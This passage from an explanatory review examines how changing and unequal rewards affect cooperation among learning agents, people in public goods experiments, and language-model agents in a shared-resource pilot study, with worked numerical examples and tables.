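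The problem becomes strategic when several agents can influence one another. In the concert game with payoffs of 3 and 2, if one player persuades the other to share its taste, both can get 3 every time. But each would rather do the persuading, and if both succeed, they swap preferences and still disagree.

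## Can changing rewards bring cooperation about?

Changing rewards can help agents cooperate if the changes depend on something useful, such as how the agents have behaved or what they still have to learn. Uncoordinated changes can do harm, as the Provide/Take game shows.

### Swapping roles in Provide/Take

When an altruist meets a selfish agent in Provide/Take, the altruist provides and the selfish agent takes. The total payoff is 2, but the altruist gets −1 every round and its partner gets 3. If the agents swap orientations after every round, each round still has one altruist and one selfish agent, so the total stays at 2, but each agent now averages 1.

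Suppose instead that each agent is selfish or altruistic at random, independently of the other, and doesn't know its partner's orientation. In half of the rounds, there is one agent of each kind and the total is 2. In a quarter, both are selfish and earn nothing, and in the remaining quarter, both are altruistic and the total is −2. The expected total falls to 0.5.

| How orientations change | Rounds with one of each kind | Average total | Average for each agent |
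|---|---|---|---|
| Never | All | 2 | −1 and 3 |
| The agents swap every round | All | 2 | 1 and 1 |
| Each changes at random | Half | 0.5 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| Both are selfish, then both altruistic | None | −1 | −0.5 and −0.5 |

In the last three rows, each agent is selfish half of the time. The totals differ only because some rows have more rounds in which one agent is selfish and the other is altruistic. If these rounds make up a share q of the total, and the remaining rounds split evenly between two selfish agents and two altruists, the average total is 3q − 1.

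Swapping spreads the burden of providing without raising the total, but it depends on good timing. If one agent misses a swap, the pair moves from the second row to the last and stays there until someone corrects the error.

### Fixed inequality in evolving populations

Evolutionary simulations are another way to study changing rewards. Agents in these simulations tend to copy neighbours that earn more rather than work out which action is best, so profitable strategies spread. To judge what changing the rewards adds, we first need to know how fixed, unequal rewards affect cooperation.

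Perc and Szolnoki (2007), in *Social diversity and promotion of cooperation in the spatial prisoner's dilemma game*, placed 90,000 players on a square grid, where each played against its four neighbours. Two cooperators earned 1 each, and a defector earned b, which is more than 1, from a cooperator. All other payoffs were 0. After each round, player i compared its total payoff Pᵢ with that of a random neighbour j, and copied j's strategy with probability

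1 / (1 + exp[(Pᵢ − Pⱼ)/0.1]).

Each player also had a scaling factor ξ, drawn once at the start. When two players met, both their payoffs were multiplied by 1 + ξ, using the lower of their two factors. Neighbours therefore always played for equal stakes, but some players had more valuable games than others.

Cooperation survived greater temptation to defect when the factors varied. For each distribution, the table shows the value of b at which cooperators died out when the factors were spread most widely.

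| Distribution of scaling factors | Cooperators die out at |
|---|---|
| All equal | b = 1.01 |
| Uniform | b = 1.20 |
| Exponential | b = 1.28 |
| Power law (a few very high factors) | b = 1.34 |

Perc and Szolnoki explain that neighbours tend to copy high-ranking players, which helps those who cooperate and hurts those who defect. If the stakes are 1, a defector with four cooperating neighbours earns 4b, but it earns nothing once they all copy it. A cooperator whose four neighbours copy it earns 4 and keeps earning it. When neighbours had similar factors, much of the benefit disappeared, because high-ranking defectors no longer depended only on low-ranking followers.

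The lower of two factors is usually below average, so this rule also reduced the average stakes, by a third with the uniform distribution. But the results were nearly the same when the higher factor set the stakes, which suggests that they were due to inequality rather than lower stakes.

Francisco Santos, Marta Santos and Jorge Pacheco reached a similar conclusion in 2008 for public goods games, where group members contribute to a common pot. They argued that social diversity can lead cooperation to evolve in human groups, according to Science 2.0's *Social Diversity Improves Cooperation And Group Fitness*. Players in their model had different numbers of neighbours, and so joined different numbers of games.

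### Adding change to inequality

In *The effects of time-varying rewards on the evolution of cooperation*, Rezaei and Kirley (2009) let rewards change during a spatial Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent had a strategy, as well as attributes that could control how many rounds it played and how large its rewards were. Updating the payoffs changed the level of cooperation the population settled at.

These rewards were unequal as well as changing, and Rezaei and Kirley stress unequal payoffs and social diversity in their conclusion. Perc and Szolnoki's results show that inequality can raise cooperation even when rewards stay fixed. Isolating the effect of change would require comparing fixed and changing rewards that have the same degree of inequality at every moment.

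Rapid change may support cooperation less well than slow change. In Perc and Szolnoki's model, a high-ranking defector suffers because its neighbours have time to copy it. If ranks changed every round, the defector might lose its rank before its neighbours copied it, and another player would bear the consequences. Slow change would disrupt this process less.

Whether cooperation lasts after the rewards stop changing should depend on the final rewards. The fixed-inequality results suggest that it can last if the rewards stay unequal, but even a small temptation to defect could eliminate it if they become equal.

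### When defection leads to a poorer game

Rewards can also change in response to what the agents do. According to Martin Nowak in the Harvard Gazette's *Studying games to understand the evolution of cooperation* (2018), evolutionary research on repeated encounters had assumed that players face the same payoffs each time. *Evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* (Hilbe, Šimsa and colleagues, 2018), which Nowak co-authored, drops this assumption.

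In a two-player model, cooperating lowers a player's payoff by c and raises its partner's by b₁ in a rich game or b₂ in a poor one. The players play the rich game only if both cooperated in the previous round.

Suppose c = 1, b₁ = 1.8 and b₂ = 1.2. Both players use a strategy called win-stay, lose-shift, cooperating if they made the same choice in the last round and defecting if they didn't. If one player defects once, both defect in the next round, and then both cooperate again. The table compares what a player earns over these three rounds by defecting once and by cooperating throughout.

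| Game | Always cooperating | Defecting once |
|---|---|---|
| Always rich | 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 2.4 | 1.8 + 0 + 0.8 = 2.6 |
| Always poor | 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.6 | 1.2 + 0 + 0.2 = 1.4 |
| Poor after any defection | 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 2.4 | 1.8 + 0 + 0.2 = 2.0 |

A player gains by defecting in either game alone, but not when defecting moves the players from the rich game to the poor one. The defector then loses twice, because its partner stops cooperating for a round and the next round of cooperation is worth less. For very patient players, the partner's strategy is stable if 2b₁ − b₂ ≥ 2c. In a fixed game, the condition is b ≥ 2c.

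Players could also sustain cooperation in a fixed game by threatening to defect forever if anyone defects, but a single mistake would then end cooperation. Win-stay, lose-shift recovers from mistakes, which is valuable in an evolving population.

In Hilbe and colleagues' simulations, populations quickly reached full cooperation for reasonable parameter values, even though neither game alone produced much cooperation. The effect was greatest when b₁ was intermediate. In the example, cooperation depends on feedback when b₁ is between 1.6 and 2. Below that range the double loss is too small to sustain cooperation, and above it the players would cooperate in the rich game even without feedback.

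If the state includes which game the players are in, their reward functions never change, as in the earlier example of apple prices. Even the payoffs stay the same as long as both players cooperate. The prospect of a poorer game is enough to keep them cooperating. But if the players stayed in the rich game whatever they did, defecting once would again earn 2.6 instead of 2.4, and the strategy would no longer be stable.

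Knowing which game they are in can make players more or less likely to cooperate. In *The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games*, Kleshnina, Hilbe and colleagues (2023) found cases where cooperation was possible only when players had precise information about the state, and others where it was most common when they had none. The example suggests one way that information could hurt. Both players must cooperate in the poor game, for only 0.2 each, before they can return to the rich one. Players that recognise the poor game may decide that cooperating there isn't worth it, and then they never leave.

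### When plenty encourages defection

In Hilbe and colleagues' model, cooperation leads to a game in which cooperation is more valuable. Joshua Weitz and colleagues studied the opposite case in 2016, where cooperators restore a shared resource but a plentiful resource makes defection more attractive. A simple version of their model has two equations:

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 − 2n),
dn/dt = n(1 − n)(3x − 1).

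Here x is the share of cooperators, and n is the state of the resource, from 0 (exhausted) to 1 (full). Cooperators become more common when n is below ½ and less common when it is above ½. The resource recovers when more than a third of the population cooperates.

Suppose the resource is plentiful and most agents cooperate. Defectors spread, and once fewer than a third of agents cooperate, the resource declines. When it falls below half, cooperating becomes more rewarding than defecting and spreads again, which eventually restores both the resource and the temptation to defect.

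In this version, the cycle repeats without growing or shrinking. Averaged over a full cycle, a third of agents cooperate and the resource is half full, however wide the swings are. The feedback therefore keeps cooperation from dying out, but doesn't raise its average level when the swings are larger. With other payoffs, the swings can shrink towards a steady mix of cooperators and defectors, or grow until the population alternates between nearly everyone cooperating and nearly everyone defecting.

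Stopping the changes would end the cycle, and the result would depend on when they stopped. If the resource stayed above half full, cooperators would disappear. If it stayed below half, everyone would eventually cooperate, but the resource would never recover.

### Random payoffs as a way to find cooperation

A designer who controls training can temporarily change the agents' rewards and then restore the original ones. This is useful if the agents would keep cooperating under the original rewards but are unlikely to learn to cooperate under them.

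The Stag Hunt is such a case. *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which two agents earn 4 each if both hunt a stag and 1 each if both hunt hares. If only one hunts the stag, that agent gets −10 and the other gets 3. An agent does better on average by hunting the stag only if its partner does so with a probability above 11/12.

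Suppose each agent starts with a random probability of hunting the stag. If neither probability is above 11/12, both agents learn to hunt hares. The chance that they learn to hunt the stag is therefore at most 1 − (11/12)², or about 16 per cent. If the penalty for hunting the stag alone is 100 instead of 10, the chance is at most 2 per cent.

Tang and colleagues' method trains many pairs of agents, each on different random payoffs, and then tests them in the original game. Suppose it draws all four payoffs independently between −1 and 1. In a quarter of draws, hunting the stag is dominant, so both agents learn it. In another quarter, each agent does best by matching its partner, and by symmetry half of these pairs settle on the stag. Each draw therefore has a 37.5 per cent chance of success, and the chance that at least one of N draws succeeds is 1 − 0.625ᴺ. (The paper's theorem gives a lower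 bound of 1 − 0.6ᴺ, which seems slightly too high.)

With ten draws of random payoffs, the method finds the stag about 99 per cent of the time, while ten ordinary training runs with a penalty of 100 would succeed at most 18 per cent of the time. Randomizing the payoffs helps because the original penalty no longer affects what the agents learn.

In larger games, the method trains each pair of agents on a fixed set of rewards, and the amount of reward for particular events differs between pairs. It then selects the pair that does best under the original rewards and continues training that pair on those rewards.

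In Monster-Hunt, for example, two agents on a grid earn 5 each for catching a monster together and 2 for eating an apple. An agent that meets the monster alone loses 2. When the experimenters made apples worthless and rewarded agents for meeting the monster alone, the agents often learned to wait for it together in one spot. After more training on the original rewards, the selected agents used the best strategy, which is to meet first and then chase the monster together. Standard methods did not find this strategy, even when the agents shared their rewards.

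The improvement was also large in a version of Agar.io, a game in which cells grow by eating smaller ones. Two agents can catch prey more easily together, but the larger may eat the smaller. In a version with no penalty for losing mass, a population trained on the original rewards scored 3.3. Agents trained with no reward for eating each other scored 6.0 in the original game, and 8.9 after further training on its rewards. Scores are averages over three training runs.

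Cooperation lasted in these games because, under the original rewards, the agents had little to gain by abandoning it. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, further training on the original payoffs would teach them to defect again.

The pairs that the method doesn't select can still serve as training partners. Tang and colleagues trained an agent against cooperative and competitive partners in Agar.io, then switched its partner's type halfway through a test. When the partner switched from competitive to cooperative, the agent scored 2.5 in the second half, compared with 3.6 for a cooperative specialist and 1.1 for a competitive specialist. After the reverse switch, it scored 0.7, close to the competitive specialist's 0.8.

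### Random preferences and uncertain partners

In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, selfish agents can have good reason to cooperate if their partners reciprocate. But two selfish learners often start defecting before either learns to reciprocate, so neither discovers the benefit of cooperating.

Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, tackled this by giving agents new preferences about each other's rewards in every training episode. Agent i's effective reward is

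Tᵢ₁r₁ + Tᵢ₂r₂ + … + Tᵢₙrₙ,

where rⱼ is agent j's environment reward and Tᵢⱼ is the weight that agent i gives it. The weights form a matrix T, and each agent's weights add up to 1. If each agent puts all its weight on its own reward, the agents are selfish.

At the start of each episode, the method divides the agents into random groups. For each agent, it draws random weights between 0 and 1 for the members of its group, including itself, and scales them to add up to 1. For example, an agent with draws of 0.6 for itself and 0.2 for its only partner would have weights of 0.75 and 0.25. Agents give no weight to anyone outside their group.

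In Baker's repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 2 and raises its partner's by 4. In a single round, an agent should cooperate if the weight it puts on its own payoff is below 2/3. With two agents, half of the episodes put them in separate groups, where both are selfish. When they are in the same group, three quarters of the possible draws of the weights favour cooperation. So about 37.5 per cent of agents have a reason to cooperate even without expecting anything in return, and the rest need the prospect of a future benefit.

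Each agent sees the weights with its own random errors and knows roughly how large those errors are. An agent may therefore know how much it cares about its partner but have little idea whether its partner cares about it. Baker hypothesized that agents in this position would learn to judge partners by their actions.

In the tests, the agents played the original selfish game, without the shared preferences or the errors. Agents trained only with selfish rewards defected. Those trained with random preferences cooperated with copies of themselves. They also defected more against a partner that always defected than against one that always cooperated. Cooperation emerged sooner when the errors during training were larger.

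Baker then changed parts of the training method to see what was necessary:

| Training | Behaviour in the selfish game |
|---|---|
| Both agents see the weights with the same errors | They defect |
| Errors differ but are equally large on average | They cooperate, but often even with constant defectors |
| Group members share rewards almost equally, with no errors | They never learn to reciprocate |
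| Agents never meet earlier versions of the policy | Reciprocity is much less stable |

Random preferences therefore led to reliable reciprocity in this game only when the agents also knew different things about their relationship. In Cleanup and Harvest, however, random preferences led to high collective returns whether or not the agents observed them exactly.

Baker also found some evidence that agents learned each other's reputations. Three agents took turns, with two playing while the third watched. Agents trained with uncertain preferences were more likely to defect against a player they had seen defecting, even if they had never played against that player. But their judgement was far from perfect. In a harder test, agents cooperated more with a partner they had already cooperated with than with a constant defector, by up to 60 per cent in some runs.

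In another game, Oasis, three agents needed food but there was enough for only two. Agents trained with random preferences died less often and earned more on average than selfish ones. With large uncertainty, however, two agents learned to work together to keep the third away from the food, and that agent suffered up to 90 per cent of the deaths.

Baker's results show that cooperation can outlast the preferences that produced it. They don't show whether cooperation would survive further learning, because the agents did not continue training on selfish rewards. It might survive in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where an agent that defects against a reciprocating partner can lose more than it gains. But agents would still need to defect against defectors, and they might forget how if they rarely met any.

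### Moving from individual to team rewards

A designer can also change rewards on a fixed schedule. OpenAI Five, a system that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019, controlled a team of five characters called heroes. As *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes, each hero's reward was

(1 − τ) × own reward + τ × team average,

where τ is a setting called *team spirit*. Training started with τ at 0.3 and raised it to 1, when all five heroes had identical rewards. Low team spirit early in training reduces the variation in the learning signal. The schedule therefore postpones the credit assignment problem until the heroes have learned basic skills.

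In a second run, called Rerun, the developers started to raise τ from 0.3 to 0.8 after 13 days. They planned to raise it to 1 later, but Rerun reached the original system's skill level before they did.

| Team spirit | Weight on own reward | Weight on each teammate's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.06 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

At the end of Rerun, each hero's own reward still counted more than twice as much as a teammate's, so the heroes didn't need identical rewards to reach that level of play. But the developers also changed the learning rate, planning horizon and amount of exploration during Rerun, so it doesn't show how much the changing team spirit contributed.

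The finished system played its matches without further learning, so its teamwork did not depend on the schedule continuing. Returning to individual rewards would have been a harder test of whether cooperation could last, but the schedule never did so.

### Letting agents learn how much to share

A designer can let agents adjust their own rewards instead of setting a schedule. *Learning to Learn Group Alignment* (Radke and Tilbury, 2023) extended the earlier credo experiments, in which fixed weights determined how much each agent's reward depended on its own results, its team's and the whole population's.

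Each agent has two policies. One chooses actions in Cleanup, and the other adjusts the agent's three weights in steps of 0.2. The second policy acts only once every 96 episodes, so the first has time to learn from the new rewards. Both are trained to increase the agent's effective reward.

Because agents with different weights can contribute different shares of their rewards to the common pool, the method divides the pool in proportion to each agent's weight on the population. Suppose an apple picker gets a reward of 10 and puts a weight of 0.2 on the population and 0.8 on itself, while a cleaner gets no reward and puts all its weight on the population. The picker contributes 2 to the pool. The cleaner receives 1/1.2 of this, or about 1.67, and the picker ends up with about 8.33. The cleaner gives up nothing by choosing a high weight, because it has no reward of its own to share.

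Radke and Tilbury started six agents with identical rewards based only on the population average. Agents that could adjust their reward weights ended with an average reward of about 320, compared with 264 for agents whose weights stayed fixed. Each figure is an average over four runs.

In one run, three agents initially cleaned the river and three picked apples. One cleaner gave more weight to itself and its team for a while, and later became a picker. This left two cleaners and four pickers, the same division of labour that agents with suitable fixed weights had learned before.

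*Dynamic Reward Sharing to Enhance Learning in the Context of Multiagent Teams* (Tilbury and Radke, 2025) reported a larger gain of 34.2 per cent over agents with fixed, identical rewards. Tilbury and Radke then trained a new set of agents from scratch, using the different weights that the first set had learned but keeping them fixed.

The new agents earned more than those whose weights had changed during training. They also earned slightly more than agents with a fixed focus on their teams, the best arrangement found earlier, and their rewards after sharing were much more equal. In this task, changing the weights helped find good rewards, but agents did better when they learned from those rewards without further changes.

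## Do people and language-model agents behave as these models predict?

The learning agents in the previous sections maximise rewards that a designer sets. People respond to payments, but they also care about fairness and what others do, and an experimenter can't set those preferences. Language-model agents may have no explicit reward.

As the models predict, people cooperate more when they give up less by doing so. But they also cooperate when selfish agents would not, and they sometimes don't cooperate even when cooperating would earn them more.

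### The public goods game

Most of the evidence on people comes from the *public goods game*. For example, four players might each receive 20 tokens per round and choose how many to put into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally among the four, regardless of who contributed, so each contributed token returns 0.4 tokens to every player.

| Choices | Each contributor earns | Each free rider earns | Group total |
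|---|---|---|---|
| All four contribute everything | 32 | – | 128 |
| Three contribute everything, one keeps everything | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| One contributes everything, three keep everything | 8 | 28 | 92 |
| All four keep everything | – | 20 | 80 |

Each token a player contributes returns 0.4 to each of the four players, so the contributor loses 0.6 and the group as a whole gains 0.6. Economists call the 0.4 the *marginal per capita return*. With four players, the game is a social dilemma if this return is between ¼ and 1. Repeating the game doesn't change the prediction for selfish players if everyone knows which round is the last. They contribute nothing in the last round, so they have nothing to lose by contributing nothing in the round before, and so on back to the first round.

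People don't play this way. *Heterogeneity and Cooperation* (Kölle, 2012) tested a version with groups of three. Players with identical characteristics contributed about 60 per cent of their tokens in the first round and almost nothing by the tenth.

### Why contributions decline

Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr asked people in 2001 how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the others. About half were *conditional cooperators*, who give more when others give more. Another 30 per cent were free riders, who give nothing regardless of what the others do. Most of the rest gave more as the others' average rose to a certain point, then gave less as it rose further.

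A mix of these types can make contributions fall even if no one's preferences change. Suppose a group has three conditional cooperators and one free rider, who contributes nothing. Each conditional cooperator contributes 12 tokens in the first round and then matches the average that the other three members gave in the previous round. That average is always two thirds of what each conditional cooperator gave, so their contributions fall by a third every round.

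This can happen without free riders. If all four players are conditional cooperators but each gives only 80 per cent of what the others gave, contributions fall by a fifth every round.

| Contribution of each conditional cooperator | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four who match the others exactly | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Three who match exactly, plus a free rider | 12 | 8 | 2.4 | 0.3 |
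| Four who give 80% of what the others gave | 12 | 9.6 | 4.9 | 1.6 |

Fischbacher and Gächter tested these explanations in 2010. They recorded people's conditional contributions, then had the same people play repeatedly and state what they expected others to give. They concluded that contributions declined mainly because of imperfect matching, with many people wanting to contribute somewhat less than the others, and that differences between types mattered less. A group can therefore end up free riding even though most of its members aren't selfish, and removing the free riders would not prevent it.

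*Human cooperation in groups* (van den Berg, Molleman and colleagues, 2015) found that a large majority of people respond to how uneven the contributions in their group are, as well as to the average contribution, though they differ in how they respond to the unevenness.

### Three kinds of inequality

The players in the standard game are symmetric, but they don't have identical rewards, because a token that one player keeps is worth nothing to the others. Experimenters can add further differences. *Cooperation and coordination in heterogeneous populations* distinguishes between differences in endowment, productivity and benefit from the public good.

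| Difference | Example | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Endowment | One player gets 30 tokens and another gets 10 | How much each can contribute |
| Productivity | One player's tokens count three times in the pool | What a contribution produces |
| Valuation | One player earns 1.5 from each token in the pool and another earns 0.5 | What the same pool is worth to each player |

Players can differ in endowment, productivity or valuation, but only a difference in valuation means that they benefit differently from the same public good. In a warehouse, endowment would correspond to a robot's battery life, productivity to its speed, and valuation to how much its reward rises when the fleet delivers a parcel. Experiments on unequal endowments or productivity therefore provide only indirect evidence about how different reward functions affect cooperation.

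### Different returns within one group

Fisher, Isaac and colleagues (1995), in *Heterogenous demand for public goods*, studied ten groups of four people who had played similar games before. Each contributed token paid every player 0.6 cents. A kept token was worth 2 cents to two of the players and 0.8 cents to the other two, so their marginal returns from contributing were 0.30 and 0.75. Contributing a token cost a low-return player 1.4 cents and a high-return player only 0.2 cents, so both kinds of player would earn the most by contributing nothing.

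The experiment tested whether players respond only to their own returns or also to other players'. High-return players might set an example that raises everyone's contributions, or low-return players might discourage the rest. Fisher and colleagues called these possibilities "seeding" and "poisoning of the well".

They found no strong evidence of either. The mixed groups' average contribution fell between those of uniform high-return and uniform low-return groups in 18 of 20 rounds. Within the mixed groups, high-return players contributed more than low-return players in every round. High-return players usually contributed slightly less in mixed groups than in uniform ones, and low-return players slightly more, but most of these differences were not statistically significant. The figures for uniform groups came from earlier experiments, which makes small differences hard to interpret.

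An earlier study that Fisher and colleagues describe did find a poisoning effect. In a two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, people with a high reward for cooperating cooperated less when their partner's reward was low. The players in the 1995 experiment knew only that others' returns might differ from theirs, so they had less reason to react to the difference.

The experiment also changed people's rewards by swapping the two pairs' returns after ten rounds. The new high-return players contributed more than the other pair in all ten remaining rounds. The gap was statistically significant in each of those rounds, but in only one of the first ten. People evidently adjusted to their new rewards, at least when the rewards changed once and the experimenter told them about the change.

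Frequent changes may have a different effect. In *Anomalous Behavior in Linear Public Goods Experiments*, Palfrey and Prisbrey gave each person a new random value for kept tokens every round. According to Fisher and colleagues, players who would earn more by free riding contributed much less than such players did in most other experiments. Constant change might make it harder to reciprocate, because a low contribution could mean that a player is selfish or that kept tokens are worth a lot to them this round. But returns also differed between players in every round, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of change.

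### The same incentive with different consequences for others

Kölle's experiment compares valuation and productivity directly. It had 138 participants in fixed groups of three, and each player received 20 tokens per round. In uniform groups, each contributed token paid every player 0.5. The other groups had one special member:

- In *valuation groups*, the special member received 1.5 from every token in the pool, whoever contributed it. The others still received 0.5.
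- In *productivity groups*, each token from the special member counted three times, so it paid all three players 1.5.

Special members in both kinds of group earned 1.5 for each token they contributed and 1 for each token they kept. If everyone were selfish, special members would contribute all 20 tokens and ordinary members would contribute none, so the average contribution per member would be 6.67 in both kinds of group. The table gives the actual averages over ten rounds, followed by the averages over ten more rounds in which players could punish one another. Reducing another player's earnings by 3 tokens reduced the punisher's by 1.

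| Group | Ordinary members | Special member | Everyone | Everyone, with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 9.54 | – | 9.54 | 16.53 |
| Valuation | 6.38 | 15.93 | 9.56 | 12.83 |
| Productivity | 12.64 | 16.19 | 13.82 | 18.88 |

The special members contributed about the same amount in both kinds of group, but the ordinary members contributed twice as much in productivity groups as in valuation groups. Kölle attributes this difference to people caring about how the benefits are divided. If everyone contributes everything, each player in a productivity group earns 50, while in a valuation group the special member earns 90 and the others earn 30 each. Ordinary members of a valuation group lose half a token for each token they contribute, and they fall further behind the special member.

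Behaviour over time fits this explanation. In valuation groups, ordinary members adjusted their contributions in response to one another's but not to the special member's. In productivity groups, they responded to both. Contributions stayed high until the last round in productivity groups but fell in valuation groups.

The special members of valuation groups also gave less over time, even though every token they held back lowered their own earnings. This differs from what the models predict. In the Provide/Take game, a pair with different rewards does well because one agent provides and the other takes. Different rewards also led people in the valuation groups to take different roles, but the special members seem to have resented making most of the contributions.

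Punishment was also less effective in valuation groups. It raised contributions in every uniform and productivity group, but 5 of the 16 valuation groups contributed less once it was available, and earnings within these groups became more unequal. Equal contributions don't produce equal earnings in a valuation group, so players may disagree about who deserves punishment. This resembles the normative disagreement between trained agents described earlier. But all groups played the rounds with punishment second, so experience could explain some of the change.

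Without punishment, the valuation groups contributed as much as the uniform groups and earned more, because their tokens produced more. But they earned only 69 per cent of the most they could have earned, compared with 83 per cent for uniform groups and 86 per cent for productivity groups.

### Different valuations don't always prevent cooperation

People don't seem to need a shared view of fairness to cooperate. Otten, Buskens and colleagues (2020), in *Heterogeneous groups cooperate in public good problems despite normative disagreements*, first asked people how much players with different returns ought to contribute. They then formed some groups whose members agreed and others whose members disagreed, and had them play a public good game with punishment. The groups whose members disagreed still cooperated. However, Kölle's results suggest that unequal benefits can reduce cooperation.

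Differences in what people stand to lose can even help them cooperate. Waichman (2019) studied a game in which a group has to contribute enough to prevent dangerous climate change. Groups whose members faced different losses from failure succeeded more often than groups whose members faced equal losses. Unequal endowments made no significant difference, whether or not the losses were equal.

The target is a likely reason for the contrast with Kölle. In Kölle's game, an ordinary member loses by contributing another token, whatever the others do. When a group is close to a target, one more contribution can prevent a large loss, so contributing can be in a player's own interest. Different losses may also make it clearer who should give more. However, *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games* (Wang, Hilbe and Zhang, 2026), which studies differences in resources and productivity,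 finds that inequality can raise a group's total payoff when returns rise steadily with contributions but lowers it when the group must reach a target.

### Matching endowments to productivity

Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues (2019), in *Social dilemmas among unequals*, examined two kinds of inequality together. In their game, player i has an endowment eᵢ and a productivity rᵢ, and contributes a fraction xᵢ of the endowment. With n players, player i's payoff per round is

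(1/n) Σ rⱼeⱼxⱼ + (1 − xᵢ)eᵢ,

where the sum runs over all players. After each round, another follows with probability δ. Full cooperation can be an equilibrium only if every player with a positive endowment satisfies

(δ/n) Σ rⱼeⱼ ≥ (1 − rᵢ/n)eᵢ,

where the sum now leaves out player i. The right side is what player i gains by withholding everything this round, and the left side reflects what the others' future contributions are worth to player i.

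The experimenters tested five two-player arrangements online, with 39 to 42 pairs in each. The last two columns of the table, calculated from the formulas, give the lowest δ at which full cooperation can be an equilibrium and how much full cooperation would add to the players' total endowment.

| Arrangement | Endowments | Productivities | Lowest δ | Highest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full equality | 50, 50 | 1.6, 1.6 | 0.25 | 60% |
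| Unequal endowments | 75, 25 | 1.6, 1.6 | 0.75 | 60% |
| Unequal productivities | 50, 50 | 1.9, 1.3 | 0.37 | 60% |
| Aligned: the more productive player has more | 75, 25 | 1.9, 1.3 | 0.23 | 75% |
| Misaligned: the more productive player has less | 25, 75 | 1.9, 1.3 | None | 45% |

In the misaligned arrangement, the richer player would earn 72.5 per round if both players contributed everything, but 75 without any cooperation. The other player's threat to stop cooperating therefore could not keep the richer player contributing in full. In the aligned arrangement, the player with the weaker incentive per token has few tokens to withhold, and the other player can retaliate by withholding many.

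In the experiment, people likewise contributed much more in the aligned arrangement than in the misaligned one, and aligned pairs gained more than pairs in any other arrangement. Part of their advantage arose because more of the tokens belonged to the player who could use them best, which raised the possible gain.

Aligned pairs also settled on a rule more easily. When the poorer player contributed everything, most richer players did too, even though this meant giving three times as many tokens. In misaligned pairs, the richer player often matched only the number of tokens the other player gave.

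Making endowments more unequal can therefore sometimes help cooperation when players already differ in productivity, but the table shows that it makes cooperation harder when they are equally productive. An extreme concentration of tokens rules out full cooperation in every case that Hauser and colleagues analyse. Their model also allows players to benefit differently from the public good, but the experiment didn't vary this, so it doesn't test whether players with different rewards for the same outcome cooperate better.

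### Agreeing despite different rewards

Michael Kearns and colleagues studied this in 2009 with a game about agreement rather than contribution. In each of 81 experiments on "biased voting", 36 people in a network had one minute to agree on one of two options. Players earned something only if all 36 chose the same option in time. Some earned more from one option and some from the other. Each player could see only their neighbours' current choices.

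The game is a larger version of the concert game described earlier. The players have no reason to free ride, since holding out is useful only if everyone else eventually gives in.

Three of the findings bear on different rewards:

- In some kinds of network, the option that a minority preferred consistently won. A few well-connected people can influence many neighbours, who see what looks like a local majority.
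- Groups reached agreement more reliably when they included people with especially strong preferences. In a coordination problem, someone who won't switch can give others something to coordinate on, although two such people on opposite sides could block agreement.
- Groups also did better when people knew that others had opposing incentives.

Stubborn players tended to earn more, just as inflexible agents can when they bargain. Knowing about the conflict seems to have helped people give way, perhaps because they could see a neighbour's resistance as a preference rather than a mistake.

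These experiments give some reason to hope that people with different rewards can reach an agreement when everyone needs one, but not that the agreement will reflect what most of them want.

### Language-model agents that follow a cooperative pattern

An agent built on a language model usually gets its goal from a prompt and its tendencies from training. The model doesn't learn from the game's payoffs while it plays, and it may pursue, ignore or misunderstand them.

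In *Same Method, Different Task*, Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) tested how language-model agents respond when payoffs have lasting consequences. They ran 540 agents in groups of four, with 180 each from Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick and Amazon Nova Pro. In each of eight periods, an agent could request up to 36 units from a shared stock that partly refilled afterwards.

Each group played under one of three conditions. In the first, the prompt described the payoffs, but they had no later effect. In the second, each agent started with a reserve of 50 units, which grew by what it requested and shrank by 20 each period, and the experimenters removed any agent whose reserve reached zero. An agent needed to request about 14 units per period on average to survive. In the third, the prompt contained only the scenario, without an explanation of what happened to the units agents requested.

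After the game, each remaining agent stated the amount it would take at each of ten possible levels of the others' average request. The table shows how many agents would take less as the others' average request rose, a pattern Downes and colleagues classify as cooperative.

| Model | Cooperative type, payoffs without consequences | Cooperative type, payoffs with consequences | Agents removed when payoffs had consequences |
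|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 92% | 96% | 22% |
| Llama | 100% | 100% | 25% |
| Nova | 95% | 51% | 32% |

None of the 493 agents that completed the questionnaire said it would take the maximum whatever the others did. In the 2001 human study, 30 per cent of participants were free riders. Consequences changed some agents' answers. When others took little, Llama agents with a reserve said they would take about 12 units less than those without one, and Nova agents about 9 less. Claude agents' answers hardly changed.

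The agents played less uniformly than these labels suggest. When payoffs had no consequences, Claude agents took about 18 units more in the final period than in the middle of the game, and Llama agents took about 9 more. When payoffs had consequences, the increase was 6 units for Claude agents and close to zero for Llama agents.

#### What the pilot can't establish

The environment contained no social dilemma, as Downes and colleagues acknowledge. Agents always received everything they requested, even if the stock was empty, and the stock could never run out permanently, so one agent's request had no effect on another's outcome. The absence of free riders therefore doesn't show that the agents would have resisted a real temptation to exploit others. However, some agents were removed for taking too little when taking more would have harmed nobody, which suggests that many followed the cooperative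 story in the prompt rather than the rules of the game.

The comparison with people also has a problem, because Downes and colleagues treat agents that take less when others take more as the counterpart of human conditional cooperators. Conditional cooperators reciprocate, giving less when others give less, so in a game about taking they would take more when others took more. No more than 5 per cent of agents did this, except among Nova agents facing consequences, where 27 per cent did.

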